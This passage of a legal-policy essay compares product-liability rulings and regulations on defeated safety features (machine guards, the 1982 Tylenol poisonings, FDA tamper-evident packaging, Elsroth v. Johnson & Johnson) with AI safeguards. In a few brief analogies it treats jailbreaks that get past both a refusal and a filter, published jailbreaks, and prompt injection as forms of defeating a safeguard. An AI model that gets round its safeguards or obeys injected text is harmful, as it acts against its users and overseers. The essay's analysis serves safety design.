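| Accident | North Carolina | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: guard and interlock disabled | The claim fails. ITEK's advice to remove covers would matter only if it counted as the seller's instructions for this press. | The removal was probably foreseeable if the practice was already common when Ryobi made the press. Jones knew the danger, so she would have to argue that fear of losing her job left her no choice. |
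| Davis: hand controls removed | The claim fails, because the employer went against the manual. | The engineer's testimony suggests that the removal was foreseeable. Davis would still have to show that the warning was inadequate. |
| Germann: guard bar left unattached | The claim probably fails, since poor maintenance counts as an alteration. "Ordinary wear and tear" does not, so Germann could argue that vibration loosened the bolt. | The claim probably survives, because routine servicing required someone to take off the bar. |
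| Anderson: screwed-on guards removed | The claim fails even if the guards were badly designed. | The removal was probably foreseeable. Anderson knew of warnings to keep his hands out, which might cost him the whole award and not just the 25 percent he lost in Arizona. |

North Carolina's rule is simple to apply and lets makers predict their costs, but it means these lawsuits give them no reason to fix a guard that nearly every customer removes. Even some business-friendly drafters have moved away from it. *Amendments to Product Liability Act Section-by-Section Analysis*, notes to a business-backed model law published by the watchdog site ALEC Exposed, describes replacing an absolute defence for altered products with one limited to alterations the seller could not reasonably foresee. The drafters cite Michigan's statute as an example.

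### How much a second layer counted

Steven Iliades, the plaintiff in the Michigan case, worked at a 500-ton press that moulded rubber parts. Its maker had fitted a light curtain, a set of beams across the opening that stopped the press when interrupted. In June 2011, Iliades leaned in to collect fallen parts without switching the press to manual mode. Once his body was behind the beams and no longer interrupting them, the press restarted by itself and trapped him between its plates for about 15 minutes. Some other presses at the plant would have stayed off until somebody reset them.

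A Michigan appeals court eventually held that the worker's conduct was misuse but that the maker could have foreseen it, and the Michigan Supreme Court's *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2019) left that ruling in place. Justice Zahra dissented. He accepted that a maker might foresee a worker ignoring one precaution, but not a worker ignoring the light curtain, the manual mode, the tool for grabbing parts and all his training. Zahra argued that makers have less incentive to provide "multiple layers" of precautions if the extra ones hardly reduce their liability.

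The argument has some force, because an accident that requires several failures is less likely than one that requires a single failure, but it assumes that the failures are independent. The wish to save a few seconds explains why Jones's press had lost both its guard and its interlock. Iliades got past the light curtain by leaning far into his press, which also put him in danger. An AI developer that adds a filter to a model trained to refuse would face the same objection if one jailbreak often got past both. Zahra also credited the maker with training Iliades, although the 2018 opinion attributes the instructions about the light curtain to an employee of the company where he worked.

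A second layer of protection helped makers most against the charge that the product was unsafe when sold. It settled that question in Fagg's favor, since a press that will not run without its guard is safe until someone tampers with it. The lack of an interlock on Nissei's guards, by contrast, was part of the evidence that they were defective. Smithe's three devices may have helped persuade the jury that its design was sound, but they did not excuse its silence about the guard bar. In *Davis*, a device that the blender could run without helped the makers, but only against a claim about warnings.

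Most of these judges asked whether the second layer existed and gave little attention to how easily someone could defeat it. The exceptions were Heaney, who pointed to the evidence about the interlock's wiring, and Newman, who objected that the blender could run without its controls. On Fagg's reasoning, an interlock that a printer could disconnect in a minute would protect the maker from liability just as well as one that took a specialist all day to defeat.

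## Regulations that say how hard a safety feature must be to defeat

Regulators have paid more attention than these judges to how easily someone can defeat a safety feature. A judge decides after an accident whether one machine was good enough, while a regulator must tell a whole industry in advance what to build. The main examples are US rules on medicine packaging and lawn mowers and European rules on factory machines, none of which requires a feature that nobody can defeat.

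### The Tylenol poisonings and the packaging rule

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, an over-the-counter painkiller. Somebody had put potassium cyanide into the capsules, whose two gelatin halves pulled apart. McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson company that made Tylenol, recalled more than 31 million bottles, according to Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* (2022). HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* notes that no court has convicted anyone of the murders.

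The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the poisoner tampered with the capsules after they left the factory, and probably after they reached the shops. An Alaska legislative file that includes a letter from a state senator, Ziegler (1983), reprints the agency's reasoning. The capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, yet all the deaths occurred in one area within a few days. One victim's bottle held both Regular and Extra-Strength capsules, which the company made separately, and only the Extra-Strength ones contained cyanide. Cyanide begins to break down gelatin after six or seven days, and the capsules investigators recovered had only started to deteriorate.

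The bottles had snap-on tops and came in unsealed cartons, which the rules of the time allowed. Those rules already required containers to keep out foreseeable sources of contamination, but the FDA had not meant them to cover tampering. Its commissioner, Arthur Hayes, told Congress that tampering had been too "uncommon and sporadic" to call for an industry-wide response. After the Chicago poisonings, Hayes said, good manufacturing practice had to account for tampering. Courts similarly come to treat a misuse that nobody predicted as foreseeable once accidents accumulate.

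The FDA published its rule on November 5, 1982, about five weeks after the first deaths. The rule, now section 211.132 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covered most non-prescription drugs. Companion provisions covered some cosmetics, such as mouthwash. It required:

- an indicator or barrier that, if broken or missing, could reasonably be expected to show consumers that someone had tampered with the package
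- a distinctive design or marking, so that a tamperer could not simply replace the barrier
- a label telling buyers what to look for

Makers had to comply in stages.

| Deadline | What had to comply |
|---|---|
| February 7, 1983 | Newly packaged capsules, liquids and most other covered products |
| May 5, 1983 | Newly packaged tablets and suppositories, plus the labels and distinctive designs for all covered products |
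| February 6, 1984 | The barrier requirement for everything still on sale, whenever it was packaged |

The FDA gave tablets a later deadline because the known ways of tampering with them were harder to do without leaving a trace. It also feared that a single early deadline would make companies compete for scarce packaging machines "as if all products presented identical risks". It exempted skin products and toothpaste because it thought tampering with them was less likely and would do less harm. The rule did not cover prescription drugs because shoppers could not reach them. The agency meant the rule to override differing local requirements, which had begun to appear within a week of the deaths.

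The FDA stated that tamper-proof packaging "is not possible" and would treat any label suggesting otherwise as false and misleading. Goettel (1988) quoted the FDA's "not possible" statement in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about a later poisoning.

### What counted as resistance

The definition of "tamper-resistant" depended on whether a buyer could see that a package had been tampered with, and had little to do with how hard the package was to open. Organizations of health professionals and consumer groups worried that elderly people and people with impaired hands would be unable to open the new seals. The FDA replied, in amendments printed in the Federal Register (1983), that they had misunderstood the term. A fragile paper seal over the mouth of a bottle could qualify because, although a tamperer could break it easily, a buyer would see that it was torn.

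The agency therefore had to judge how hard it was to open and repair a package without leaving a trace. For example, it rejected the cellulose band, a plastic band that makers put on wet around a bottle cap, because many people outside the packaging industry knew how to remove it and put it back. It accepted the plastic band that makers shrink around the cap with heat, because the method of removing it was not well known and required familiarity with commercial packaging techniques. Similarly, it defined a "distinctive" design as one that nobody could duplicate with commonly available materials or processes.

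This is close to a real standard of resistance. It assumes a tamperer with ordinary materials and ordinary knowledge, and asks whether the feature would hold up against that person. It also means that a feature can stop complying although nothing about it has changed. By the time of FDA's *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), a guide for enforcing the rule, the agency had withdrawn its approval from several features it had once accepted:

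- cartons with glued end flaps
- ordinary tape seals, because people could peel them off and reapply them
- tinted wrappers, because the public might be able to buy the same material

An AI refusal can lose its value in the same way, when somebody publishes a jailbreak that previously took an expert to find.

### From "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident"

Three more people died in 1986 in cases involving two-piece capsules. In 1989 the FDA required such capsules to have two protective packaging features, or one if the maker had sealed the two halves together. In 1991 two people in Washington State died after taking poisoned capsules from packages of Sudafed, a cold medicine.

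The Sudafed packaging complied with the FDA's rule and showed all the evidence of tampering that the rule required, but the victims still took the capsules. The tampering was crude. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994), a proposal to amend the rule, reports that the counterfeit capsules were larger than real ones, contained powder of the wrong colour, and lacked the brand name and the blue band around the middle. The poisoner had cut the foil backing, and the lot numbers on the blister card and the carton did not match.

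The agency considered banning two-piece capsules or moving them behind the pharmacy counter, but decided against both because many people find capsules easier to swallow and some medicines do not work well as tablets. It also thought a ban might make shoppers less careful about everything else.

The final version, the FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), required makers to seal every two-piece capsule and to use at least one protective feature on the package. The agency said it would be virtually impossible for a tamperer to separate and rejoin a sealed capsule without leaving obvious signs. It estimated that 22 products still lacked seals and that each would need a $250,000 machine, for a total of $5.5 million.

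Sealing capsules protects better against the method used in Chicago than the one used in Washington. Genuine Sudafed capsules already had a band, and the poisoner avoided it by substituting different capsules. The FDA replied that if every company sealed its capsules, tamperers would have fewer unsealed ones to substitute. That would make such a crime harder to prepare, but it would not help a buyer who failed to notice the wrong size, colour and markings.

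The 1998 rule also replaced "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident". The FDA had refused to make this change in 1983 because an aerosol can resists tampering without necessarily showing it. By 1998 it had decided that the old term could mislead people into thinking a package was difficult to breach, and it banned labels that implied this. LegalFix's online copy of the regulation, *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products*, still uses the old term in a sentence condemning drugs that are not in a "tamper-resistant package".

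The new term implies that the package does not protect anyone by itself, and that the buyer has to act on the information it gives. One member of the public objected that this shifted the burden from drug companies to "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The FDA disagreed, pointing out that companies had to pay for the new seals, but it accepted that consumers "must take some responsibility for protecting themselves". Another person wanted packages that actually resisted tampering, which the agency thought impractical because elderly and disabled people would have trouble opening them.

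The agency's honesty about the limits of packaging is better than a reassuring label. But the rule works only if buyers notice evidence of tampering, and researchers had already tested whether they do.

### Whether people notice tampering

*Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* (Sneden, 1983), a master's thesis at Michigan State University, began with a trial run in which nobody had tampered with anything. Forty-three staff and students of the university's packaging school examined 34 ordinary packages. They gave 1,367 answers, and in 296 of them, about 22 percent, they said that someone had tampered with the package. Seventy-four percent of the people who examined one package suspected tampering. Small manufacturing flaws and damage from handling seem to have caused many of these false alarms.

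The main experiment used eleven kinds of package, including shrink bands, a breakaway cap, a tape seal, membrane seals and a glued box. Sneden kept one package of each kind untouched. A panel of two or three knowledgeable people was to open a second one, remove some of the contents and repair it, using bare hands, common tools or easily bought solvents. The panel chose whichever method was easiest to carry out and hardest to detect. People with no training in packaging then handled the samples as if about to buy them, and chose an answer for each on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". None of them saw both versions of the same package.

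People could not reliably tell whether a package had been tampered with. Seventy-five percent failed to identify a package correctly when the panel had opened and repaired it, and 30 percent failed when it was untouched.

None of the samples fully met the new federal rule, because each lacked the required label, a distinctive design or both. Packages that complied might have done better. On the other hand, the participants knew that they were looking for tampering, and shoppers who aren't looking for it would probably notice less.

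*An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* (Iwaszkiewicz, 1991), another Michigan State thesis, answers part of the objection that people might notice more tampering once they opened the package at home. Interviewers showed consumers five kinds of protection: a shrink band, a membrane seal, a plastic overwrap, a blister pack and a jar-lid button that pops up when the vacuum is lost. Before and after the consumers opened each package, the interviewers asked them whether someone had tampered with it. Opening the packages helped consumers detect tampering, but every type of protection still failed to some degree. People often looked in the right place but missed the signs of tampering.

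Iwaszkiewicz also distinguished tamper-resistance, which is how hard it is to open and repair a package without leaving evidence, from tamper-evidence, which is how apparent the tampering is to an observer. The FDA's original term had covered both. A regulator could measure tamper-resistance by giving packages to skilled tamperers, and tamper-evidence by showing the tampered packages to ordinary buyers.

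In its 1994 proposal, the FDA mentioned the Michigan State research and suggested a performance standard based on how likely consumers were to spot tampering within a set time. By 1998 it had dropped the idea, arguing that measurable standards might rank technologies prematurely and that a general requirement left companies free to innovate. The FDA's own observation in 1994 that few new technologies had appeared since 1982 weakens the argument about innovation. Without a measurable standard, a manufacturer could satisfy the rule with a feature that three in four buyers would misread.

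### Lawn mowers and the owner's patience

A medicine package protects the buyer from tampering by a stranger, but the person most likely to defeat a lawn mower's safety feature is the owner, who finds that the feature gets in the way of mowing.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a standard for walk-behind power mowers in 1979. It estimated that mower blades were injuring about 77,000 people a year. Under the standard, the blade turns only while the operator holds a control on the handle, and it must stop within three seconds of the operator letting go. Restarting the blade takes a second action, to prevent accidental starts.

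The Commission required mowers with only a manual starter to stop the blade while leaving the engine running. Stopping the engine is the cheapest way to stop the blade, but owners would have to pull the cord to restart it after every pause to move a branch or empty the grass bag. The Commission expected some owners to get tired of this and disable the control. A company that preferred to stop the engine had to fit a powered starter.

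This approach gives the owner less reason to defeat the control without changing how hard the control is to defeat. The interlock in *Anderson* gave the owner more reason to defeat it, because tripping it could stop production for two hours.

Mower companies challenged the standard in *Southland Mower Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the blade control requirements, including the three-second limit. It struck down a separate test of whether a foot could reach the blade through the discharge chute, because the Commission had too little evidence for it. The agency could require a fairly expensive mechanism across a whole industry, but it needed evidence for each part of the rule.

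Congress weakened the arrangement in 1981. It allowed pull-cord mowers to have a control that stops the engine, provided that the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or a protective shield runs all the way around the mower. Either condition helps keep feet away from the blade during starting, and a cord near the handle is more convenient than one on the engine. But the owner still has to pull the cord after every pause, the annoyance the Commission had tried to remove.

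### Factory machines in Europe

Under the European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006, guards and protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the directive, keeps this requirement. The regulation's general date of application, as corrected after publication, is January 20, 2027, and the directive governs until then.

The surrounding requirements help define "easy", which is vague on its own. Guards must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and allow people to change tools and do maintenance, if possible without removing the guard. Fixed guards must need a tool to open, and their fasteners must stay attached to the guard or the machine when someone removes the guard. Where possible, a guard must not be able to stay in place without its fasteners. That last provision deals with a problem like the one in *Germann*,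 where a guard bar hung from a single bolt for months.

Reed-Prentice knew that its customer could not do the job with the gate intact. A maker in that position would have trouble complying with these rules, because they require guards to be designed to allow access for necessary work. The New York court, by contrast, left that problem to the customer.

Legal requirements have not stopped people from defeating guards. European law already prohibited guards that were easy to bypass when the federation of German workplace accident insurers published a survey of metalworking in 2006. The survey found that people had manipulated about 37 percent of protective devices on machines, permanently or from time to time. This figure is approximate because it depends on what respondents knew and were willing to admit, but the practice was clearly not confined to a few reckless employers.

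ISO 14119, an international standard for guard interlocks, starts with the reasons people defeat them. Its 2013 edition tells designers to consider each task people perform on a machine, such as setting it up, clearing a jam or cleaning it. They then ask whether someone can do the task with the interlock working, and whether defeating the interlock would make the task faster or more convenient. If there is a motive to defeat it, the designer should first try to remove that motive, for example by adding a mode that runs the machine slowly and under special controls while the guard is open.

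The standard calls for making the interlock harder to defeat only if a motive remains. It covers defeat by hand or with readily available objects, such as tape, wire, coins, screws or a spare key. The designer can mount the switch out of reach, hide it, or fix it with fasteners that are difficult to undo. The designer can also use a coded switch, which responds only to a matching part on the guard. The standard grades coded switches by the number of possible codes: up to 9 is low, 10 to 1,000 is medium, and more than 1,000 is high. A spare part from another machine is unlikely to defeat a switch in the highest grade.

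Even that switch would not have saved Gerald Robinson's hand, because his employer cut through the gate and left the interlocks working. The standard's earlier step would have been more useful, because a designer following it would have learned that the bead factory could not work with the gate intact.

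## Elsroth v. Johnson and Johnson: poisoned capsules in sealed packaging

The FDA's packaging rule came too late for the seven people who died in the Chicago area in 1982. Their families sued the makers of Tylenol but settled before any court decided whether a drug company had to protect its customers from a poisoner. A federal judge in New York took up that question in 1988, in a case about a woman who died from poisoned capsules sold in a package with three seals.

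### The Chicago families' suits

In 1983 the law firm Corboy & Demetrio sued on behalf of the families of Mary McFarland, 31, and Mary Kellerman, 12. These first suits alleged that the capsules were unreasonably dangerous because they contained cyanide when they were bought. The suits did not challenge the packaging. Philip Corboy, one of the lawyers, said the sellers would be responsible even if "some madman" had added the poison before the product reached the market.

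That theory was reasonable against a shop, which had sold a poisoned bottle, and the Kellerman suit named the supermarket chain as well as the manufacturer. It was weaker against the manufacturer, because the evidence suggested that the capsules were clean when they left the factory. The families needed to show that the product was already defective at that point, and the obvious defect was the lack of a seal.

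By 1991 the lawyers were calling it the Tylenol packaging case, and the complaint had grown to 112 pages and 70 counts. The families now argued that the companies should not have sold capsules without tamper-resistant packaging. According to Corboy & Demetrio's press statement *Confidential Settlements Obtained for Families in Tylenol Packaging Cases* (1991), the families settled on May 13, just before jury selection. Their lawyers had 40 to 50 witnesses ready. The amounts are confidential, but Corboy said the money would put at least eight children through college. Leonard Ring, who represented the other families, called the settlement a "business proposition" and said the companies had not admitted liability.

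The families' settlement with the companies set no precedent, so Corboy & Demetrio's *The Tylenol Cyanide Deaths and the Legacy of the Lawsuits* overstates the result when it refers to "the fact" that a drug maker could be held responsible for a stranger's deliberate act. The companies had reasons to pay even if they expected to win, since the families' lawyers predicted a six-week trial followed by two or three years of appeals.

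It is hard to say who would have won. The families had a good argument on design, because Tylenol was back on sale in better-protected packages within about five weeks of the deaths. Foreseeability would probably have been harder to prove, since tampering had been rare before 1982.

### Roberts's argument for liability

When the suits were new, Roberts (1983) set out a theory in *Anatomy of a Defect* that would have supported them. No American court had yet decided whether a manufacturer was liable for criminal tampering, so Roberts argued from general principles. He relied mainly on the law of California, where courts had been sympathetic to injured consumers.

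Roberts argued that a design "inordinately susceptible to criminal tampering" can be defective, and that the defect can be a cause of the injury even when a criminal's act comes in between. He thought this result served the purposes of product liability, because victims can rarely collect from the criminals, who tend to be poor or in prison, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to make tampering harder. The makers of Tylenol could reply that regulations allowed unsealed bottles in 1982, but Roberts cited a judge's 1932 remark that a whole industry can be at fault for being slow to adopt available technology.

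The theory depends on the word "inordinately". Somebody can tamper with almost any product, so a court needs something to compare the product with, such as a better seal or a different form of the same medicine. The plaintiff in *Elsroth* tried both.

### Diane Elsroth's death

By 1986 McNeil was selling Tylenol capsules in a carton with its end flaps glued shut. Inside, a plastic shrink seal covered the cap and neck of the bottle, and a foil seal covered its mouth.

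On February 4 of that year, Harriet Notarnicola bought a box at an A&P supermarket in Bronxville, New York, and put it away unopened. Three nights later Diane Elsroth, who was visiting Notarnicola's son Michael, complained of a headache. Michael opened the box, saw nothing wrong with the flaps or either seal, and brought her two capsules and a glass of water. She went to bed feeling unwell and was dead by the next day. The capsules had contained a lethal dose of potassium cyanide.

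The FDA found one other poisoned bottle, in a Woolworth shop in the same village. Judge Goettel of the Southern District of New York explains in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) that the two bottles came from different batches, made in different places at different times, and that investigators found no other contaminated product from either batch. The parties therefore agreed that the tampering happened after the product left McNeil's control. Most likely somebody bought or stole the package, replaced the medicine in several capsules with cyanide, resealed everything and put the box back on the shelf. The FBI concluded that only highly sophisticated methods could detect the tampering. The murder was still unsolved when Goettel ruled.

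John Elsroth, who administered her estate, sued A&P and McNeil for $1 million in compensation, $500,000 for expenses and financial losses, and $92 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct. Johnson & Johnson, McNeil's parent company, dropped out of the case by agreement, but its name stayed in the title.

Goettel applied New York law and granted summary judgment to both companies on every claim. He suspected that a sympathetic jury would side with Elsroth on any disputed facts, so he assumed those facts in Elsroth's favour. He thought it better to decide the legal questions at once than to hold a trial and then set aside the verdict.

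### The supermarket

Elsroth argued that the 1982 poisonings had put A&P on notice, and that it should have kept Tylenol behind the counter like a prescription drug. Goettel replied that such a duty would have no natural limit, because other painkillers were just as vulnerable and a less skilled poisoner might instead target fruit in an open crate. Shops would have to keep nearly everything behind the counter, which would cause "societal chaos".

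This leaves out a narrower duty that would cover only two-piece capsules, or only Tylenol, which poisoners had now used twice. But A&P had no special knowledge of packaging, and the FDA had allowed shops to keep selling sealed capsules from open shelves.

Goettel did not decide whether a shop has a more modest duty to use staff or cameras to guard against tampering on its premises. Such a duty could not help Elsroth because the parties agreed that the tampering had happened somewhere else. Goettel asked whether A&P could have prevented the crime, and he said the answer would be the same even if an A&P employee had committed it.

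The second claim against A&P, like the one Corboy had first made in Chicago, was that a shop is strictly liable for selling a poisoned product. Section 402A helps this claim because even a careful seller can be liable under it. Goettel accepted that the capsules were unreasonably dangerous when A&P sold them. He also rejected A&P's argument that only a manufacturing mistake counts as a defect, since a shop might spoil a product while handling it. But he held that the defect must come from making or selling the product, and a criminal outside both processes had caused this one. Otherwise shops would have to insure their customers against crime. Elsroth recast the claim as a breach of the implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, and lost for the same reason.

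That limit is easier to defend as policy than as a reading of section 402A. A grocer who sells a sealed can of spoiled food is strictly liable even though the grocer could not have known the food was spoiled. A&P was in much the same position, but a grocer can usually recover the cost from the company that caused the problem, and nobody could find the person who poisoned the Tylenol.

### The three seals

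Elsroth also claimed that the package was defective because it was not tamper-resistant enough. His main evidence was that someone had tampered with it without leaving visible signs, although the FDA required packaging that could reasonably be expected to show tampering.

Goettel applied the risk-utility test from *Voss*. The painkiller was plainly useful, as its enormous sales showed. McNeil knew from its own research that a determined person with sophisticated methods could get past the seals without leaving signs that an ordinary customer would notice. One of its officials called such people "the Rembrandt kind of criminals". But the FDA had said that no package could be tamper-proof, and McNeil had combined three of the features on the agency's list. Goettel ruled that no reasonable person could find the package defective. (His sentence on this point accidentally puts the comparison backwards,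 so that the risks outweigh the utility, but the rest of the opinion makes his meaning clear.)

McNeil's compliance with the FDA's rule counted in its favour but was not decisive. Goettel called it "pertinent" to the balance of risk and utility, but still asked whether a safer package was feasible. The companies had also argued that the federal rule overrode state claims about design and warnings. Goettel did not decide this argument because he had already dismissed the claims on other grounds.

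#### The missing expert

Elsroth had to show that a safer design was feasible. His lawyer stated that alternatives would have given "better protection against tampering", but offered no documents or expert statement to support this. Judge Goettel listed some alternatives, including film wrappers, bubble packs and breakable caps, but had no evidence before him that any of them was better than the packaging McNeil had used.

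This gap in the evidence is enough to justify the result. Elsroth proposed nothing that a court could test, while Chow's expert in the drain cleaner case had at least proposed a particular lye solution, and Bigelow in *Brown* had proposed a particular screw thread. A claim that an AI model should have been harder to jailbreak would fail for the same reason if the plaintiff could not name a safeguard that would have worked better.

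Goettel's further reasoning is less convincing. He suggested that Elsroth would have brought "a virtually identical" claim if McNeil had used a bubble pack and the killer had got through that, and he concluded that Elsroth was really demanding a tamper-proof package. But one seal can be better than another without being perfect. If a bubble pack would have stopped nine in ten of the people who could get past McNeil's seals, it would be a safer design, even though the tenth person's victim might also sue.

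He also assumed that getting past these seals took unusual skill, though nobody knew how the tamperer had done it. Sneden's panel had fooled most people using only simple methods, and some of its packages had the same kinds of seal as McNeil's. The FBI's finding suggests that the tampering with Elsroth's package was better than the panel's. Still, an expert could have run similar tests to compare McNeil's seals with the alternatives, which might have produced the evidence Goettel found missing.

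#### A carton that was only glued shut

Goettel said he could have understood the claim if McNeil had "simply glued shut the cardboard carton". He seems to have accepted that a maker can be liable for a stranger's crime if its package is too easy to tamper with. By 1992 the FDA had stopped accepting glued end flaps as a protective feature. McNeil's defence would have survived that change because its package had two other seals, but a company that relied only on the flaps would have struggled to make the same defence.

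This remark also fits the Chicago families' claims. Their bottles had no seals, so even a careless tamperer could have left no trace. *Elsroth* applied New York law and did not bind an Illinois court, but the families could have drawn on it to argue that the three seals were the safer design that the plaintiff in *Elsroth* never identified.

### Capsules and the missing "safety gate"

Elsroth had a better argument about the capsules, because he could name an alternative. McNeil already made caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets. A capsule's two gelatin halves can be pulled apart and refilled, which is easier than poisoning a solid tablet. The FDA had said in 1982 that tablets were less vulnerable, and the poisonings that year had shown that somebody might exploit the difference.

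The companies relied on *Robinson*, in which the bead factory cut a hole in its machine's safety gate and the maker was not liable. They argued that if a maker is not liable when a customer foreseeably alters a gate, it can hardly be liable when a criminal poisons a capsule. Goettel thought that they put too much emphasis on *Robinson* and that it did "not entirely control" the claim. The machine had a working gate when the maker sold it, and he thought the court would almost certainly have called it defective if it had never had one. Elsroth's complaint was that the capsule never had one. On his account, a caplet has a "safety gate" in that it is harder to tamper with, and a capsule leaves the factory without one.

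This is a good reading of *Robinson*, which protects a maker only if its product was not defective when sold. Goettel therefore could not reject the claim just because a stranger had altered the capsules. He had to decide whether McNeil should have sold the medicine in a form that was harder to alter.

#### The handgun cases

Goettel looked for an answer in cases about "Saturday Night Specials", which are small, cheap handguns. In the 1980s, people shot by criminals tried suing the manufacturers. They argued that the criminal use of these guns was foreseeable, and that low prices, easy availability and small size made them more attractive to criminals than other firearms. Goettel saw the same two elements in Elsroth's claim, since tampering was foreseeable and capsules were easier to tamper with than caplets.

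The gun plaintiffs nearly always lost. Some courts held that a manufacturer has no duty to design a product that criminals cannot misuse. Others held that the design was reasonable as a matter of law, partly because legislatures knew about the problem and had not banned the guns. Goettel knew of one contrary decision, Maryland's *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), which other courts had criticized. Maryland later replaced the *Kelley* rule by statute.

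The judge thought McNeil's case was stronger than the gun makers', because Tylenol was far more useful to society and came with seals that reduced the risk of crime. Gun crime was also much more common than product tampering.

However, the analogy has two weaknesses. A gun is designed to be able to hurt people and would be useless otherwise, whereas the ease of opening a capsule contributes nothing to pain relief. Some customers preferred capsules because they found them easier to swallow or thought they were stronger, but by 1988 McNeil was selling "gelcaps", solid caplets with a thin gelatin coating, which offered much the same advantage.

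The victims also differed in that the people shot with cheap handguns had no part in the sale, while Diane Elsroth was taking a medicine exactly as its maker intended. Product liability exists primarily to protect people like her. The nearest parallel in AI is prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text that makes a system act against its own user. Someone who jailbreaks a model to hurt another person is more like the buyer of the gun.

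#### No duty to frustrate crime

Goettel gave two reasons for rejecting the capsule claim, either of which would have been enough. The first was that McNeil had no duty, because the law ordinarily does not require anyone to anticipate and prevent other people's crimes. Exceptions apply where a person's own act has exposed somebody to a high degree of risk, or where a special relationship exists, such as between an innkeeper and a guest or an employer and an employee. Elsroth argued that the 1982 deaths and the known weakness of capsules justified another exception.

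Goettel refused to make one. Caplets could reduce tampering but not end it, and anyone skilled enough to reseal the package "would have little difficulty" poisoning a caplet. He added that car makers do not compensate victims of burglars who use cars, and telephone companies do not compensate victims of telephone fraud. Making drug companies pay would raise prices for their other customers, many of them elderly and on fixed incomes.

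The point about skill is a guess, and an important one. Someone who can repair a foil seal may not be able to put a lethal dose of cyanide into a solid tablet. Elsroth would have had to prove that caplets would probably have saved this victim, which might have been as hard as Brown's task of proving that a left-handed thread would have saved him. But the FDA's view of tablets gave Elsroth at least some evidence, and on summary judgment a judge is supposed to draw reasonable inferences in favour of the party opposing the motion.

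The comparison with cars and telephones is not very close either. Elsroth proposed a caplet with the same medicine at the same strength, whereas nobody had proposed a car that was useless to burglars and just as good for everybody else.

This reasoning is also hard to reconcile with what Goettel said about packaging. He wrote that drug makers have no common-law duty to design products that "anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering". If that is true without exception, a company could sell capsules in an open jar and answer only to the FDA. Yet he had just weighed the risks and benefits of McNeil's seals and suggested that a carton that was only glued shut might have been defective, which implies some duty to frustrate tampering.

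In his conclusion, he said more narrowly that McNeil had no duty to resist "the kind of criminal tampering that took place here". On that reading, a company must take reasonable precautions against an ordinary tamperer but not against an exceptionally skilled one. This would explain both parts of the opinion, and it is close to the FDA's approach when it rejected seals that many people knew how to remove and put back. Roberts's theory could still apply in a case about a package that anybody could open without leaving a trace.

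#### Reasonable as a matter of law

Second, Goettel reasoned that even if McNeil had a duty, selling capsules was not unreasonably dangerous. The FDA knew that capsules were easier to tamper with than tablets but had not banned them. It had in effect decided that companies could reasonably sell capsules if they packaged and labelled them properly. Goettel therefore refused to judge the capsules apart from the seals around them.

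This is the sounder of his two reasons. A form of medicine that is easy to tamper with may be safe enough in a strong package, just as a machine with dangerous rollers may be safe behind a good guard. The FDA had also considered this specific choice, whereas legislatures that failed to ban cheap handguns had not necessarily considered a ban. But the FDA decided in 1982, and by February 1986 McNeil's research had shown that a skilled person could get past the seals undetected. A jury might have thought that this knowledge changed what a reasonable company would sell.

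McNeil and many other companies stopped selling capsules after the Bronxville death. In a footnote, Goettel attributed this to market pressure and the need to restore customers' confidence. He did not treat it as evidence of a defect, which is consistent with courts' usual reluctance to hold a later improvement against the company that made it.

### Warnings and punitive damages

The carton told customers not to use the product if the box was open or if the neck wrap or inner seal was broken. It also described the product as "SAFETY SEALED". Elsroth said that with these words McNeil had promised that nobody could tamper with the capsules. Goettel disagreed, since McNeil had promised that the bottle was sealed, and it was.

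Elsroth also argued that McNeil should have warned customers that the package was not tamper-proof. Goettel held that a warning would have made no difference, because no over-the-counter brand came in a tamper-proof package and the buyer would have had no safer one to choose.

The next complaint was that McNeil had not explained what to look for. Michael Notarnicola had torn off both flaps of the carton at once, and might have looked for damaged cardboard if the label had told him to open them separately. Cyanide also corrodes gelatin, so an instruction to examine the capsules might help some customers. But the evidence was that this tampering had left no detectable sign and that the cyanide had not been in the capsules long enough to damage them visibly, so a customer who followed these instructions would still have found nothing.

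The last complaint, that McNeil should have warned people that capsules were easier to tamper with than caplets, was stronger because a warning could have led Harriet Notarnicola to buy caplets instead. Goettel's answer about causation therefore did not work here, and he had to rely on duty instead. He held that a maker need not warn that criminals may misuse its product or that some versions are easier to misuse than others.

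Goettel's rejection of the warning claim now looks like the part of the ruling most open to question. He rejected it "for the same policy reasons" that he gave for design, but ten years later *Liriano* separated the duty to warn from the duty to design and showed that reasons for rejecting a design claim do not always apply to a warning claim. *Liriano* did not overrule Goettel, because it concerned a missing guard and not a crime. A court could still decide that warnings about poisoners would frighten people without helping them, but that is harder to say in this case because McNeil knew of a safer alternative.

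In a few lines, the judge rejected the claim for $92 million in punitive damages. Such damages require wilful or wanton disregard for public safety, which a company that had used three seals had not shown.

### What later courts have made of the ruling

In *Elsroth*, a federal trial judge predicted how New York's courts would decide the case. The ruling does not bind those courts or other federal judges. They may follow it if they find it persuasive, but they have sometimes reached their decisions without relying on it.

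The most direct use of Elsroth came in a case about the February 1993 terrorist bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued companies that had allegedly made the fertilizer in the bomb. It claimed they could have kept one of the ingredients, ammonium nitrate, from exploding by adding 5 to 10 percent of another fertilizer. An inventor had patented this process in 1968, partly to deter bombers, and since 1985 anyone had been free to use it.

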